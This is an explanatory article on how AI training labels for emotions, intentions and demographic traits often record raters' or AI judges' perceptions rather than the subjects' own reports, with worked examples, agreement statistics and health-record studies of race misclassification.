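# Observer judgments used in place of first-person facts in AI training labels

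## What is a first-person fact, and what does an observer's label record?

Many AI systems learn from labelled examples. People attach labels to photographs, posts or chatbot answers, and developers train a model to predict such labels on new material. If a label names the animal in a picture, anyone who knows animals can supply it. Other labels concern how a person feels or identifies, or what they meant or wanted, and that person can speak about these things with an authority nobody else has. Even so, developers mostly get these labels from paid workers or, more recently, other AI models, which guess based on the material.

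In emotion recognition, a worker might read a stranger's comment on Reddit, think the author sounds unhappy and tick "sadness". If a second worker ticks the same box, the comment enters the training set as an example of sadness, and the model learns from it to detect sadness in other people's comments. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) presents a widely used dataset built this way, with 58,009 comments and 82 raters, three or five of whom judged each comment. The raters, all native English speakers from India, were told to identify the emotions that the writer expressed. They saw only the text, without the author's name or the forum it came from, and nobody asked the writers what they felt.

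The person who wrote such a comment is the *subject* of the label. A *rater* is anyone other than the subject, human or AI, who assigns a label. The rater's tick is an *observer label*, which records what the rater perceived or inferred. A tick from the subject would be a *self-report label*. The *training target* is the quantity that a model learns to predict, and it is determined by the labels, not by the column's name. In GoEmotions, the target for the "sadness" column is roughly whether at least two raters took the comment for sadness.

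An observer's label can easily differ from what a person felt. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* gives one comment from the dataset as an example: "Good because I've been waiting since September!" One rater chose excitement and joy, another approval and relief, a third admiration, a fourth gratitude, and the last approval and desire. Only approval had two votes, so the filtered dataset labels the comment "approval", which three of the five raters had not picked. Kucharski argues that a model trained on such data can at best learn the rule for combining raters' answers, and cannot directly recover what the commenter felt.

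The question "what emotion is this?" can mean several things. Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, imagines a tweet by Sara and a reader called Li. One can ask what Sara feels, what Li thinks Sara feels, what Sara is trying to convey, or what Li feels on reading the tweet. Mohammad notes that researchers often frame their task as finding out what Sara feels, and that people misuse or misinterpret this framing perhaps more than any other. The word "expressed" in the GoEmotions instruction could refer to what Sara feels or what she is trying to convey. Either way, the labels record the judgment of a reader in Li's position, because readers assigned them.

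### Four kinds of first-person fact

A *first-person fact* is a fact about a person for which that person's own report has special standing. How much standing the report has, and why, depends on whether the fact is an identity, a felt state, an intention or a want.

A person's report of their identity may help to make it true. Woollard (2026), in *First-Person Authority over Gender*, argues that a successful claim to a gender makes the speaker that gender. A claim can fail, but an outsider would almost always need detailed personal information to be justified in thinking that it had, and a rater with a photograph has none. Woollard is describing how gender claims work in trans and trans-inclusive settings, and people who reject those practices will also reject the speaker's authority. The argument would also need a separate defence for race, where ancestry matters. Still, even someone who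 ties gender strictly to the body should grant that a rater looking at a cropped face is recording an impression.

A report of a feeling is evidence of the feeling, usually the best there is, but it doesn't create the feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised November 2026), perhaps the most widely accepted view is that knowledge of one's own mental states is more secure than other empirical knowledge, even if it is not certain. Few if any philosophers now think people are infallible about all their mental states, and a minority deny that self-knowledge is special at all. The case for its being more secure is strongest for sensations such as pain, where many philosophers see no gap between how the sensation seems to the person and how it is. The case is weaker for lasting attitudes. In the entry's example, Kate trusts her mother, but her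 therapist persuades her that she doesn't.

Some philosophers hold that intending is something people do, so they do not learn of their own intentions by observation, as they learn of the weather. An onlooker has only observation to go on. This gives a speaker authority over what they meant by a remark, though not over what the words mean in English or how a listener may fairly take them. The difference matters especially for sarcasm, because what the speaker means conflicts with the literal meaning of the words.

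Wants are more closely tied to behaviour than pains are. On most accounts, wanting lemonade partly means being ready to go to the fridge when you believe there is lemonade in it. A person's report of what they want is therefore strong evidence, but other evidence, such as what they do, can sometimes outweigh it. People are also often wrong about *why* they prefer something, which is a different question from whether they prefer it.

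### What documents and onlookers can settle

People know their date of birth from documents and relatives, and a birth certificate can correct a mistaken memory, so it isn't a first-person fact even though nearly everyone can state their own. Height isn't one either, because a tape measure can show that someone's own report is wrong. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, cite research on dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, men more often and by more. So a dataset of faces with columns for age and gender mixes a fact that outside evidence can settle with a first-person fact, even if the same rater filled in both columns at a glance.

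For some labels, a developer should want an onlooker's perception. Only viewers can say whether they find an advertisement offensive, however good the advertiser's intentions, and a viewer who says "this offends me" is reporting on themselves. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, accept third-party labels for detecting toxic language and hate speech, where a range of outside perceptions helps, and for tasks with an objective answer, such as picking out the names of people and places in a text. They doubt third-party labels for what they call private states, meaning an author's emotions, opinions and other inner experiences. Ma, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Authors Should Label Their Own Documents*, argue much more strongly for self-report, but they also concede that identifying hate speech requires a third party to judge whether a statement does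 harm.

Developers can also use emotion as a perceptual target, provided that they declare it. Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 11*, ran a contest in detecting emotion in text that drew over 700 participants and covered more than 30 languages. They defined the target as perceived emotion, the one that most people believe the speaker might have felt. They counted an emotion as present if at least two raters chose it with an intensity of 1 or more out of 3 and the average intensity exceeded 0.5. One of the entries, *Empaths at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025), states that the task does not concern the speaker's true emotions. Such a target is fine, but it would be an error to install the winning system in a counselling app and treat its output as the client's state of mind.

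### Measures of agreement

Cohen's kappa is one of a handful of statistics researchers use to compare sets of labels. It measures how much two sets of category labels agree, after discounting the agreement expected by chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The discount matters most for rare labels. If two raters each tick "sadness" at random on 5 comments in 100, they will agree on about 90 of the 100, nearly always because both left the box empty. The kappa for sadness in GoEmotions was 0.336. At the same rate of ticking, that would mean agreement on about 94 comments in 100, only slightly more than chance would produce.

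Precision, recall and F1 score one set of labels against another that is treated as the reference. Precision is the share of a model's positive labels that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's positive labels that the model reproduces. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and is high only when both are. For sadness, the model that Demszky and colleagues trained had a precision of 0.38, a recall of 0.71 and an F1 of 0.49, which means it found most of the comments labeled as sad in the reference, but most of the comments it marked as sad did not have that label.

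Researchers often measure agreement between ratings on a numerical scale with the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). Unlike ordinary correlation, CCC is lower when one rater scores everything two points higher than another, or uses a wider or narrower stretch of the scale. A CCC of 1 means perfect agreement. Speech researchers use it for valence, which runs from negative to positive feeling, and for activation, which runs from calm to excited. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested models trained on observer labels against speakers' own ratings and found a CCC of about 0.3 for valence and about 0 for activation.

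All of these numbers depend on the reference used. Ma and colleagues cite an F1 of 0.616 for annotators detecting sarcasm, measured against what the writers had intended. In GoEmotions, the reference was the pooled opinion of other raters, not how the writers felt. Kucharski calculated that the GoEmotions model, with an average F1 of 0.46 across all the emotions, predicted that pooled opinion better than 87% of the individual raters did.

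### Reliability and validity

Jacobs and Wallach, following earlier work in the social sciences, describe reliability as whether a measurement can be repeated and validity as whether it is right. Dataset builders mostly check reliability. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. Seven had calculated agreement between raters. Several of them knew that high agreement does not imply correct labels, but felt they needed it for others to accept the data.

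Harvey and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat agreement among raters as evidence of validity, because raters can agree when they share a misunderstanding of the concept, hold the same false assumption, or read an unclear instruction the same way. Adding more raters doesn't correct a shared error. If ten raters all mistake a deadpan joke for misery, averaging their labels still gives the wrong answer, just as averaging many readings from a biased ruler gives the wrong height.

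In GoEmotions, kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.749 for gratitude and 0.095 for grief. Demszky and colleagues found that raters tended to agree most on emotions with strong verbal markers, such as "thanks" for gratitude and "lol" for amusement. A high kappa may therefore mainly reflect that a feeling has a conventional word. Readers who missed the sarcasm in a bitter "thanks a lot" would agree just as strongly on the wrong label.

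When a label is meant to record perception, reliability and validity are much closer. If "sad" means "most readers would take this author to be sad", then agreement among raters nearly measures the target itself, provided the raters resemble the readers of interest. Agreement bears less directly on a first-person fact, such as whether the author was sad. The natural way to test the validity of those labels is to compare them with what subjects report, which is impossible in a dataset that holds only observer labels.

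Harvey and colleagues also sort labelling problems by source. The source is error when a rater ignores the instructions, ambiguity when the instructions are too vague, impossibility when the material does not contain enough information to determine the label, subjectivity when the answer depends on the rater's own values or beliefs, and identity when the rater is the wrong kind of rater for the job, as when an AI model supplies labels meant to capture human preferences. Managers who misidentify the source choose the wrong remedy. Some reject and refuse to pay workers who disagree with one another, when the problem is the task.

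Impossibility is the diagnosis that most often fits first-person facts, because no training will let a rater find in a twelve-word comment what the commenter left out. Harvey and colleagues suggest giving raters a way to mark an item as unanswerable, and the GoEmotions procedure shows why this matters. Raters had a checkbox for difficult items, which they used for 1.6% of examples, but they were also told to choose "neutral" if they were not certain of any emotion. Neutral made up 26% of all emotion labels. The data do not distinguish commenters who were calm, as some presumably were, from those who may have been feeling a great deal that the rater couldn't see.

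The identity category could go further than Harvey and colleagues take it. If the fact being labeled is how a particular author felt, that author is the only right rater.

### Why raters do the labelling

Researchers use observers' labels because they usually collect the material first and decide on the labels later. Demszky and colleagues drew from a pool of comments dating from 2005 to January 2019. Even if someone who commented in 2005 could be found, that person would be reconstructing a mood from long ago. Ma and colleagues, who have reason to play down this difficulty, call the reliance on third parties "simply a logistical necessity" when the labelling is retroactive, because nobody can recover the original viewpoint.

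Raters, unlike authors, are easy to find. Crowdsourcing platforms supply them in bulk, any of them can label any item, and language models now do the same work faster and for less. Authors don't obviously cost more per item. Li and colleagues paid authors $2.50 to submit and label at least five of their own posts, and paid each outside rater $2.00 to label a batch of five to ten, with six raters per post. But they got only 729 posts from 123 authors, and struggled to recruit enough people from some of the groups they wanted. A team that needs 58,000 examples and already has an archive to label will therefore hire raters.

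That explanation fits an archive better than a chatbot because the person who typed the prompt is still there when the answer arrives. A developer could ask them what they wanted.

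## What does a model learn when its labels are observers' guesses?

Once a developer has the labels, training works the same way whether they came from the subjects' own reports or from raters. For a yes-or-no label such as "anxious", the usual method penalises the model by −log of the probability it gave to the recorded label. Take a group of posts that the model can't tell apart, and let q be the fraction labelled "anxious". If the model gives each post probability p of being labelled "anxious", its average penalty is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest when p = q. So a model with enough data and capacity learns to predict how often similar posts get the label.

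A model trained on raters' labels learns to predict P(o|x), the probability that a rater ticks "anxious" (o) on seeing a post (x). The developer usually wants P(s|x), the probability that the post's author would report being anxious (s). Because the training penalty doesn't include s, more data and a bigger model bring the predictions closer to P(o|x), and closer to P(s|x) only to the extent that the two probabilities match. The same applies to a reward model, which learns to score chatbot responses from the preferences of whoever compared them.

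Observers' guesses can be far from the first-person facts they stand in for. *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (2022), a meta-analysis of 31 samples with 85,724 participants, measured how well 52 categories of words, such as words for negative feelings, predict the Big Five personality traits. The categories explained 38.5% of the variance in observers' ratings of personality, but on average only 5.1% of the variance in self-ratings. Personality is less clearly a first-person fact than a feeling is, and errors in the self-ratings would push the 5.1% down. Still, a developer who trained a model on the observers' ratings would think it predicted personality from word choice rather well, when much of what it had learned was how word choice shapes other people's impressions.

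A rater who sees only the post still has general knowledge of how people write when they are anxious, which is very useful to a model that starts with none. Observer labels work well where that knowledge is accurate. Raters who see more than the model does, such as a video when the model gets only the sound, can also pass on evidence about the particular subject.

### A thousand posts

Suppose 300 of 1,000 posts come from people who were anxious when they wrote them. Of those 300 posts, 150 show signs of anxiety. Of the other 700, 70 look anxious although their writers were not. The raters all have the same idea of what an anxious post looks like, so each rater flags the same 220 posts.

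| | Author anxious | Author not anxious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by raters | 150 | 70 | 220 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 630 | 780 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Kappa between any two raters is 1.0. Against the authors' reports, the raters' recall is 150 ÷ 300, or 50%, and their precision is 150 ÷ 220, or 68%. Raters and authors agree on 78% of posts (the 150 and the 630), but they would agree on 61.2% by chance, so kappa between them is (0.78 − 0.612) ÷ (1 − 0.612), or about 0.43.

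A model trained on these labels learns to pick out posts that look anxious. If it learns this perfectly, it will score 100% on new posts labelled by the same raters but still miss half of the anxious authors. Real raters never agree this well, but the extreme case shows that the problem can be impossible to detect from the raters' labels alone.

### Absent, overlooked and misread cues

Psychologists were studying how people judge one another long before anyone trained a model on those judgments. *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication* describes how Egon Brunswik's influential lens model applies to speech. The lens model connects the emotion a speaker feels to the emotion a listener attributes to them through features of the voice. The listener has access only to those features, and each is uncertain evidence of the speaker's emotion.

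*Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* applies David Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model to first impressions of personality. In Funder's model, an accurate judgment takes four steps. The subject must give off a relevant cue, the cue must be available to the observer, and the observer must detect it and then use it correctly. For labelling, it's convenient to merge the first two steps. A cue is *absent* if the subject never gave it off or the material didn't capture it, *overlooked* if it is in the material but raters don't use it, and *misread* if they use it and draw the wrong conclusion.

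Li and colleagues examined the posts on which outside raters' labels least matched the writers' own. One read "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove." Its writer had ticked love, excitement and optimism. A reader might guess love, but hardly anything in the words suggests optimism. Many of the other posts came from Reddit discussions, where earlier comments that the raters never saw might have shown what the writer felt. If so, showing the whole thread to raters and the model could help.

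Many authors had also labelled their posts "neutral" although the wording seemed emotional. The raters seem to have misread these posts, but some authors may have labelled theirs carelessly, since most of the self-reports that Li and colleagues suspected of being spurious were among these badly judged posts.

It is hard to tell from a single mistake whether a cue was absent or overlooked, so a better test is whether another reader does better with the same material. In the same study, human raters who shared the author's age group, gender and race found 29% of the emotions that authors had reported, averaged across emotions, with a precision of 38%. AI models found 50% with the same precision. That difference would be hard to explain if the posts had lacked the evidence, so the human raters must have overlooked some of it.

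### What more raters can fix

Real raters also make random slips. If each rater in the example independently ticks the wrong box for how a post looks one time in ten, a single rater matches the authors' reports on 72.4% of posts. A majority of five raters matches them on 77.5%, and adding more raters cannot raise the figure above 78%. Voting removes nearly all the slips, but it still misses the 150 anxious authors who show no signs and flags the 70 calm authors who seem anxious.

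*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this. In it, each voter's chance of being right, p(S), depends on a circumstance S that all the voters share. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches the probability that p(S) is below one half. Extra voters still help when S leaves each voter right more often than not, though more slowly than independent voters would. But if S makes most voters wrong, the majority stays wrong however many vote, which happens on 22% of posts in the example.

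Majority voting can even discard correct answers. If three in ten raters recognise the writer's anxiety in a flippant post, one rater picked at random will catch it 30% of the time, a majority of five raters 16% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 2%. Recording the share of raters who marked the post as anxious would at least preserve some evidence of it.

Developers increasingly use panels of AI models as raters, but the models share many of their errors. A common measure of this overlap is the effective number of independent raters, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of raters and ρ is the average correlation between two raters' errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.39,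 which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Kohli roughly estimates that panels of ten humans were equivalent to four to six independent raters.

Using better models as judges doesn't necessarily make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two chatbot responses was better. Ten judges built from five small open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, averaged 92% accuracy on one benchmark, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

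Kohli and Hossain and colleagues could measure shared error because they had reference answers, which a developer with only observer labels doesn't have. Shared error may also be worse for first-person facts. If an anxious person writes a post that shows no sign of anxiety, every sensible rater will leave the anxiety box empty and so make the same mistake.

### Why modelling each rater's errors does not help

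A more sophisticated approach estimates how reliable each rater is and weights their answers accordingly. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the classic method, which estimates observers' error rates in patient records when the true response is unavailable. Each rater gets a table, called a confusion matrix, of how often they give each answer when the truth is "anxious" and when it is "not anxious". The algorithm starts from a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It works out each rater's table from those guesses, uses the tables to revise the guesses, and repeats until the numbers settle. The final label can then match the answer of two careful raters even when three careless ones disagree.

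To combine the answers, the method multiplies probabilities, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out. For M raters,

P(o₁, …, o_M | s) = P(o₁|s) × … × P(o_M|s).

This method is valid only if the raters' answers are independent of one another once the true label is fixed. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the method's key assumption, and says the model simplifies reality but has proved very useful.

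The assumption fails badly in the 1,000 posts. Each rater has a 50% chance of flagging an anxious author. If ten raters did so independently, the expected number of unanimous verdicts on the 300 anxious authors' posts would be below one. Instead, they are unanimous on all 300. The algorithm's best fit is that the raters never make mistakes and that 22% of authors are anxious. In fact, the raters miss half of the anxious authors and wrongly flag a tenth of the others, and 30% of authors are anxious.

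The algorithm recovers whether a post *looks* anxious. Given how a post looks, the raters' remaining errors are independent, and the algorithm corrects them well. It therefore suits a developer whose stated target is how posts are perceived. It can't determine whether the author is anxious, because the raters' answers contain no information about when a post's appearance differs from its author's state.

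Medical statisticians use the same kind of model to evaluate diagnostic tests when no definitive test exists. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which tended to err together on diseased patients, and fitted a model that assumed all four erred independently. The model typically overestimated the sensitivity of the two linked tests (the share of diseased patients they detect), by a median of 9 percentage points and in some cases by about 40. It also tended to underestimate how common the disease was. Both errors are in the same direction as those in the 1,000 posts.

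The usual diagnostic checks identified the linked pair of tests only 10% to 12% of the time, and wrongly pointed to the two unlinked tests 50% to 65% of the time.

Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, found that accounting for links between tests improves the estimates substantially when researchers already know which tests are linked. Labelling projects rarely know this about their raters, and if all the raters share one culture's idea of how anxious people write, there may be no unlinked rater to compare them with. *JABER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach to AI annotation. It considers two explanations for agreement, that the label is right and that the raters share a bias, and updates the odds as new judgments arrive. But telling the two apart requires evidence unaffected by the bias, and for a feeling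 the obvious source is the person who had it.

### Relabelling with self-reports

If the model is retrained with all 1,000 posts labeled by their own authors, how much this helps depends on why the raters were wrong.

If the cues are absent, the 150 anxious authors whom raters missed wrote posts indistinguishable from those of the 630 calm authors whom raters didn't flag. If the 70 calm authors whom raters flagged also wrote just like the 150 anxious authors whom raters caught, the retrained model will give a probability of 68% (150 ÷ 220) to each post that looks anxious and 19% (150 ÷ 780) to each of the rest. The old model gave 100% and 0%. The new probabilities are calibrated, meaning that among posts given 19%, 19% of the authors are anxious. They also add up to the correct total of 300 anxious authors, though a developer who knew the raters' error rates could get that total without retraining.

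But the new model doesn't separate the cases any better. With a cut-off at 50% it flags the same 220 posts as before, and with a cut-off below 19% it flags everyone. The mathematics shows how much there was to gain. Let s be 1 for an anxious author and 0 otherwise, and let f(x) be the model's prediction. The average squared error then splits exactly into two parts:

E[(s − f(x))²] = E[(s − P(s|x))²] + E[(P(s|x) − f(x))²].

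For the old model this is 0.220 = 0.169 + 0.051. The 0.051 comes from treating a hint as a certainty, and self-report labels remove it. The 0.169 remains because the posts don't contain enough information, and no labels can reduce it. Calibration is still useful, because a service that offers help to people whose posts are flagged would know that about a third of its offers go to people who aren't anxious, and that a low score doesn't rule out anxiety.

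Training on authors' own labels helps more when raters have overlooked a cue. Suppose 100 of the 150 missed authors and 20 of the 630 calm authors keep asking other people for reassurance, a habit that raters ignore. Raters flagged none of these 120 posts, so the old model learned to ignore the habit too. By the authors' own labels, 83% of the people with the habit are anxious. A model trained on those labels also flags the 120 posts, which raises recall from 50% to 83%, precision from 68% to 74% and accuracy from 78% to 86%.

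When raters misread a cue, training on self-reports can correct the model's error. Perhaps 50 of the 70 calm authors whom raters flagged as anxious were exaggerating for comic effect ("I'm dying"), compared with only 10 of the 150 anxious authors they flagged. The model learns from self-reports that such exaggeration is a poor sign of anxiety, and it stops flagging those 60 posts. Precision rises to 88% and accuracy to 82%, while recall falls to 47%.

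Research on knee pain offers a real case of overlooked cues. Doctors grade X-rays of arthritic knees on a standard scale, but patients often report more pain than the grade suggests. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes how researchers trained a neural network on X-rays from 2,877 people, with a knee pain score as the main target instead of the doctors' grade, and tested it on another 1,295. According to *Assessing Pain Research*, the network predicted patients' own reports of pain 61% better than traditional measures and accounted for about five times as much of the difference in pain between racial groups.

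The grades record joint damage and are not guesses at pain. But the network had only the X-rays, so the images must have contained at least some evidence of pain. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, also reports that the standard grades may miss features of the knee that cause pain.

Retraining on self-reports therefore also helps diagnose the problem. If accuracy goes up, raters had overlooked or misread cues. If it doesn't, the cues may be absent, although a small dataset or a weak model could produce the same result.

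### Test sets that share the error

A developer will see these improvements only if the test labels also come from the subjects. The accuracy of the models in the example depends heavily on who labelled the test posts:

| Model | Accuracy on raters' test labels | Accuracy on authors' test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on raters' labels | 100% | 78% |
| Trained on authors' labels, cues absent | 100% | 78% |
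| Trained on authors' labels, overlooked cue learned | 88% | 86% |
| Trained on authors' labels, misread cue corrected | 94% | 82% |

The model that finds the largest number of anxious authors ranks last when it is tested against the raters' labels, so a team that chose a model by this ranking would reject the best one. The model flags 120 posts that the raters didn't, and the test counts all of them as false alarms, although 100 of their authors are anxious.

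Some of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed thought that labels could count as valid if they could be used to build an accurate model. The raters' labels in the example pass that test perfectly. Other interviewees compared their labels with "gold" labels, a smaller set that the team treats as correct, and warned that an unrepresentative gold set will systematically fail to catch problems. Gold labels often come from experts, who may well notice the requests for reassurance that other raters ignored. But even experts can't detect the author's anxiety from a post that shows no sign of it.

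Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that raters share. For a first-person fact, those trusted labels have to come from the subjects. It doesn't take many to expose a problem of this size. If a developer asked 200 of the 1,000 authors, chosen at random, about 60 would say they had been anxious, and the raters would have missed about 30 of them. The estimate of recall would be about 50%. It could be off by about 13 points in either direction, but it would still be well below 100%.

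## How well do perceived race, gender and age match what people say of themselves?

Developers can check the labels on a set of posts by writing to some of the people who posted them, but the people in photographs taken from the web are much harder to trace. Image datasets therefore mostly get their demographic labels from appearance. A rater looks at a face or body and picks a category, or a classifier trained on other raters' choices picks one. Researchers use the labels to train models that guess gender, race or age, and to check whether other systems work equally well for different groups.

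### From "woman" to "perceived gender presentation"

Open Images, Google's collection of about nine million pictures, originally sorted people into five classes: person, man, woman, boy and girl. Schumann, Ricco and colleagues (2021), in *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness*, found that this could leave some people unannotated. An image classifier proposed labels, a human confirmed them, and raters then drew boxes around whatever matched the most specific labels. If the classifier proposed "woman" but not "man", raters drew a box around the woman in a picture but not the men beside her. The process could also miss people whose appearance fitted none of the gendered classes.

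The replacement, called MIAP (More Inclusive Annotations for People), puts a box around every person and records their "perceived gender presentation" and "perceived age range". Schumann and colleagues state that these labels are a third party's assessment from visual cues, "rather than an individual's self-identified gender or actual age". They also say they do not condone using the labels to build gender or age classifiers.

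Two datasets from 2023 use the new vocabulary to different degrees. In *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023), trained raters from six countries labeled about 50,000 people. They chose between "more stereotypically female attributes", "more stereotypically male attributes" and attributes outside the gender binary, or answered that they couldn't tell. The team left race out, partly because they did not regard it as a visually salient category. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) presents PHASE, which labels 35,347 image regions that each show one person. The P stands for "perceived", and the team told both raters and users that the labels record perceptions. But the gender options are still "man" and "woman", and the paper defines demographic attributes as characteristics of people that are "intrinsic to their being".

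*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) provides perceived gender and race labels for 199,931,986 detected people, too many for human raters to label. LAION-400M is a collection of 400 million captioned web images that developers use to train image models. For gender, three vision-language models first labelled the people in a sample of three million bounding boxes. The team kept 100,000 cases, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models, trained a smaller classifier on them and ran it over the whole collection. For race, the team started with images whose captions contained words linked to a group, such as the names of countries, and kept only those to which all three models gave the same label.

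The gender classifier was 97.2% accurate on its test images, but the labels on those images came from the same three models, so a comparison with human labels is more informative. Two people labelled 648 images, and for race their average kappa with the classifier was 0.638, compared with 0.654 with each other. The classifier therefore agrees with a human about as well as another human does. It records how people look to others well, but neither kappa measures how the people in the pictures would describe themselves.

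### What the new names changed

Dataset builders have become more careful. Gustafson and colleagues forbid training on FACET's labels, and Girrbach and colleagues release their race and gender labels only to people who request them and accept terms of use.

It is less clear that the names have changed what users infer from the labels. Even Girrbach and colleagues, who discuss the limits of perceived labels at length, write in their results that about 42% of the boxes "depict men". They also found that several models disagreed with FACET's raters about gender in 10% to 13% of cases and, after looking at examples, concluded that about 10% of FACET's gender labels are noise. A rater with an unusual impression has made an error if the label means "how most viewers would see this person", but not if it means "how this rater saw this person", and the word "perceived" could mean either.

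Later papers often drop the word "perceived". *Fairness is in the details* (2025), which audits face datasets, reports that a person's gender "is determined by the majority vote of our three annotators", though it admits that this scheme represents transgender people poorly. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2026) uses the FairFace model to assign "ethnicity and gender labels" from cropped faces, with one person correcting its apparent mistakes. *ImageAttributionBench* (2026) calls the same model "a gender and race detector". The documentation of *AI-Face* (2024) says that age, gender and skin tone "can be identified through the face image".

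Four papers are too few to survey the field, and some of the researchers may think the qualifier is obvious. But it is easily lost when a classifier is trained on raters' labels, because the user then sees only a category such as "female", with nothing to indicate that it began as somebody's impression.

### Race on death certificates and in medical records

The best measurements of how much observers and subjects disagree about race come from health statistics. In the United States, a funeral director usually fills in the race on a death certificate. The director should ask the next of kin but may go by appearance. Arias, Heron and Hakes (2016), in *The Validity of Race and Hispanic-origin Reporting on Death Certificates*, matched 231,065 certificates for deaths between 1999 and 2011 to answers that the deceased, or someone in their household, had given to a national survey before the death.

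The certificates matched people's self-identified race almost every time for those who had identified as white or black, and 91% of the time for Asians and Pacific Islanders. For American Indians and Alaska Natives, the rate stayed between 51% and 55% across three decades of data, and the certificates recorded most of the others as white.

The summary of the study gives the misclassification of American Indians and Alaska Natives as 40%, which sounds milder than missing nearly half of them. The 40% is a net figure: the survey counted 1.40 times as many people in the group as the certificates did. The two kinds of figure are related by

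survey count ÷ certificate count = precision ÷ recall,

with the survey answers as the reference. A recall of 51% and a precision of 72% give a ratio of about 1.4. The ratio looks better than the recall because the certificates also put some people into the group who had not placed themselves there, and in a total the two errors partly cancel.

Even the net error was large enough to reverse a comparison of death rates. The age-adjusted death rate of American Indians and Alaska Natives was 84% of the white rate when calculated from the race recorded on death certificates, and 116% after correction.

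Where people died made a large difference. In counties on or next to tribal land, the survey count was 1.17 times the certificate count, and elsewhere it was 1.79 times. Arias and colleagues suggest that funeral directors who belong to a group, or know it well, identify its members better. If so, some of the errors come from missed or misread cues, and choosing better raters would help. But funeral directors can also talk to the family, while someone labelling a cropped photograph has only the image.

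Some of the mismatches may reflect a change in people's own answers, because whether people identify as American Indian varies a good deal over time and between places. Mismatches also continued after the period that Arias and colleagues studied. *Improving quality of mortality estimates* (2026) describes how researchers corrected death records from 2020 by linking them to the patient register of the Indian Health Service.

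Similar differences between groups appear among living people. The review *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* reports that self-identified and observer-identified race agreed for 98% of White participants and 96% of Black participants in a large US health survey, but for only 35% of Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. The survey is done by telephone, so "observer-identified" here probably means how respondents said others usually classify them.

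Medical records are weaker evidence of how accurately observers judge race, because a clerk may have asked the patient, guessed, or copied an old entry. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* lists visual inspection by clerks as one cause of errors, and cites research in which records correctly identified 70.9% of people who said they were Black and 83.8% of those who said they were Hispanic. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* compared 4,333 parents' reports of their children's race with the records of three health systems. At first 41% to 78% matched, partly because the forms offered different options. After the researchers merged categories, 79% to 88% matched.

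Records also tend to reduce people to one category. In *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, a survey of 561 patients at a children's hospital found that 26.8% had two or more races or ethnicities, compared with 11.6% in the hospital's records. The survey counted 42 patients as American Indian or Alaska Native, all in combination with another race or ethnicity, while the records counted six.

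These results suggest that a single accuracy figure for perceived race is nearly useless. Most people in the US are white or black, and onlookers classify most of them as they classify themselves, so average accuracy is high even if onlookers do badly with everyone else. In face datasets, the available labels can also cause errors. The label sets for PHASE and LAION-400M have no category for Native Americans, Pacific Islanders or people of more than one race. Even careful labeling gets these people wrong unless a PHASE rater chooses "other" or the LAION-400M classifier returns "unclear".

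The figures of 96% and above may not apply even to the groups that the datasets do include. Web images come from many countries, and the human raters who checked the LAION-400M labels often disagreed over who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern.

### Gender and age

Perceived gender looks like the safest of these labels. Three raters in PHASE agreed unanimously on the gender of 92.5% of people, with a kappa of 0.89, and for most people the perception presumably matches what they would say. But people whose gender strangers misread are a small minority, so raters can agree almost perfectly across a dataset and still be wrong about most of that group.

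*Fairness through Feedback* (2025) describes two early audits of commercial software that found large gaps in accuracy between groups. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru reported that commercial gender classifiers made errors on up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Gustafson and colleagues note that the reference labels came from annotators, so the audit compared the software's judgments of faces with other people's judgments. In 2019 Scheuerman and colleagues tested facial analysis services on photographs grouped by gender hashtag, which is closer to self-description. The services did consistently worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary people at all.

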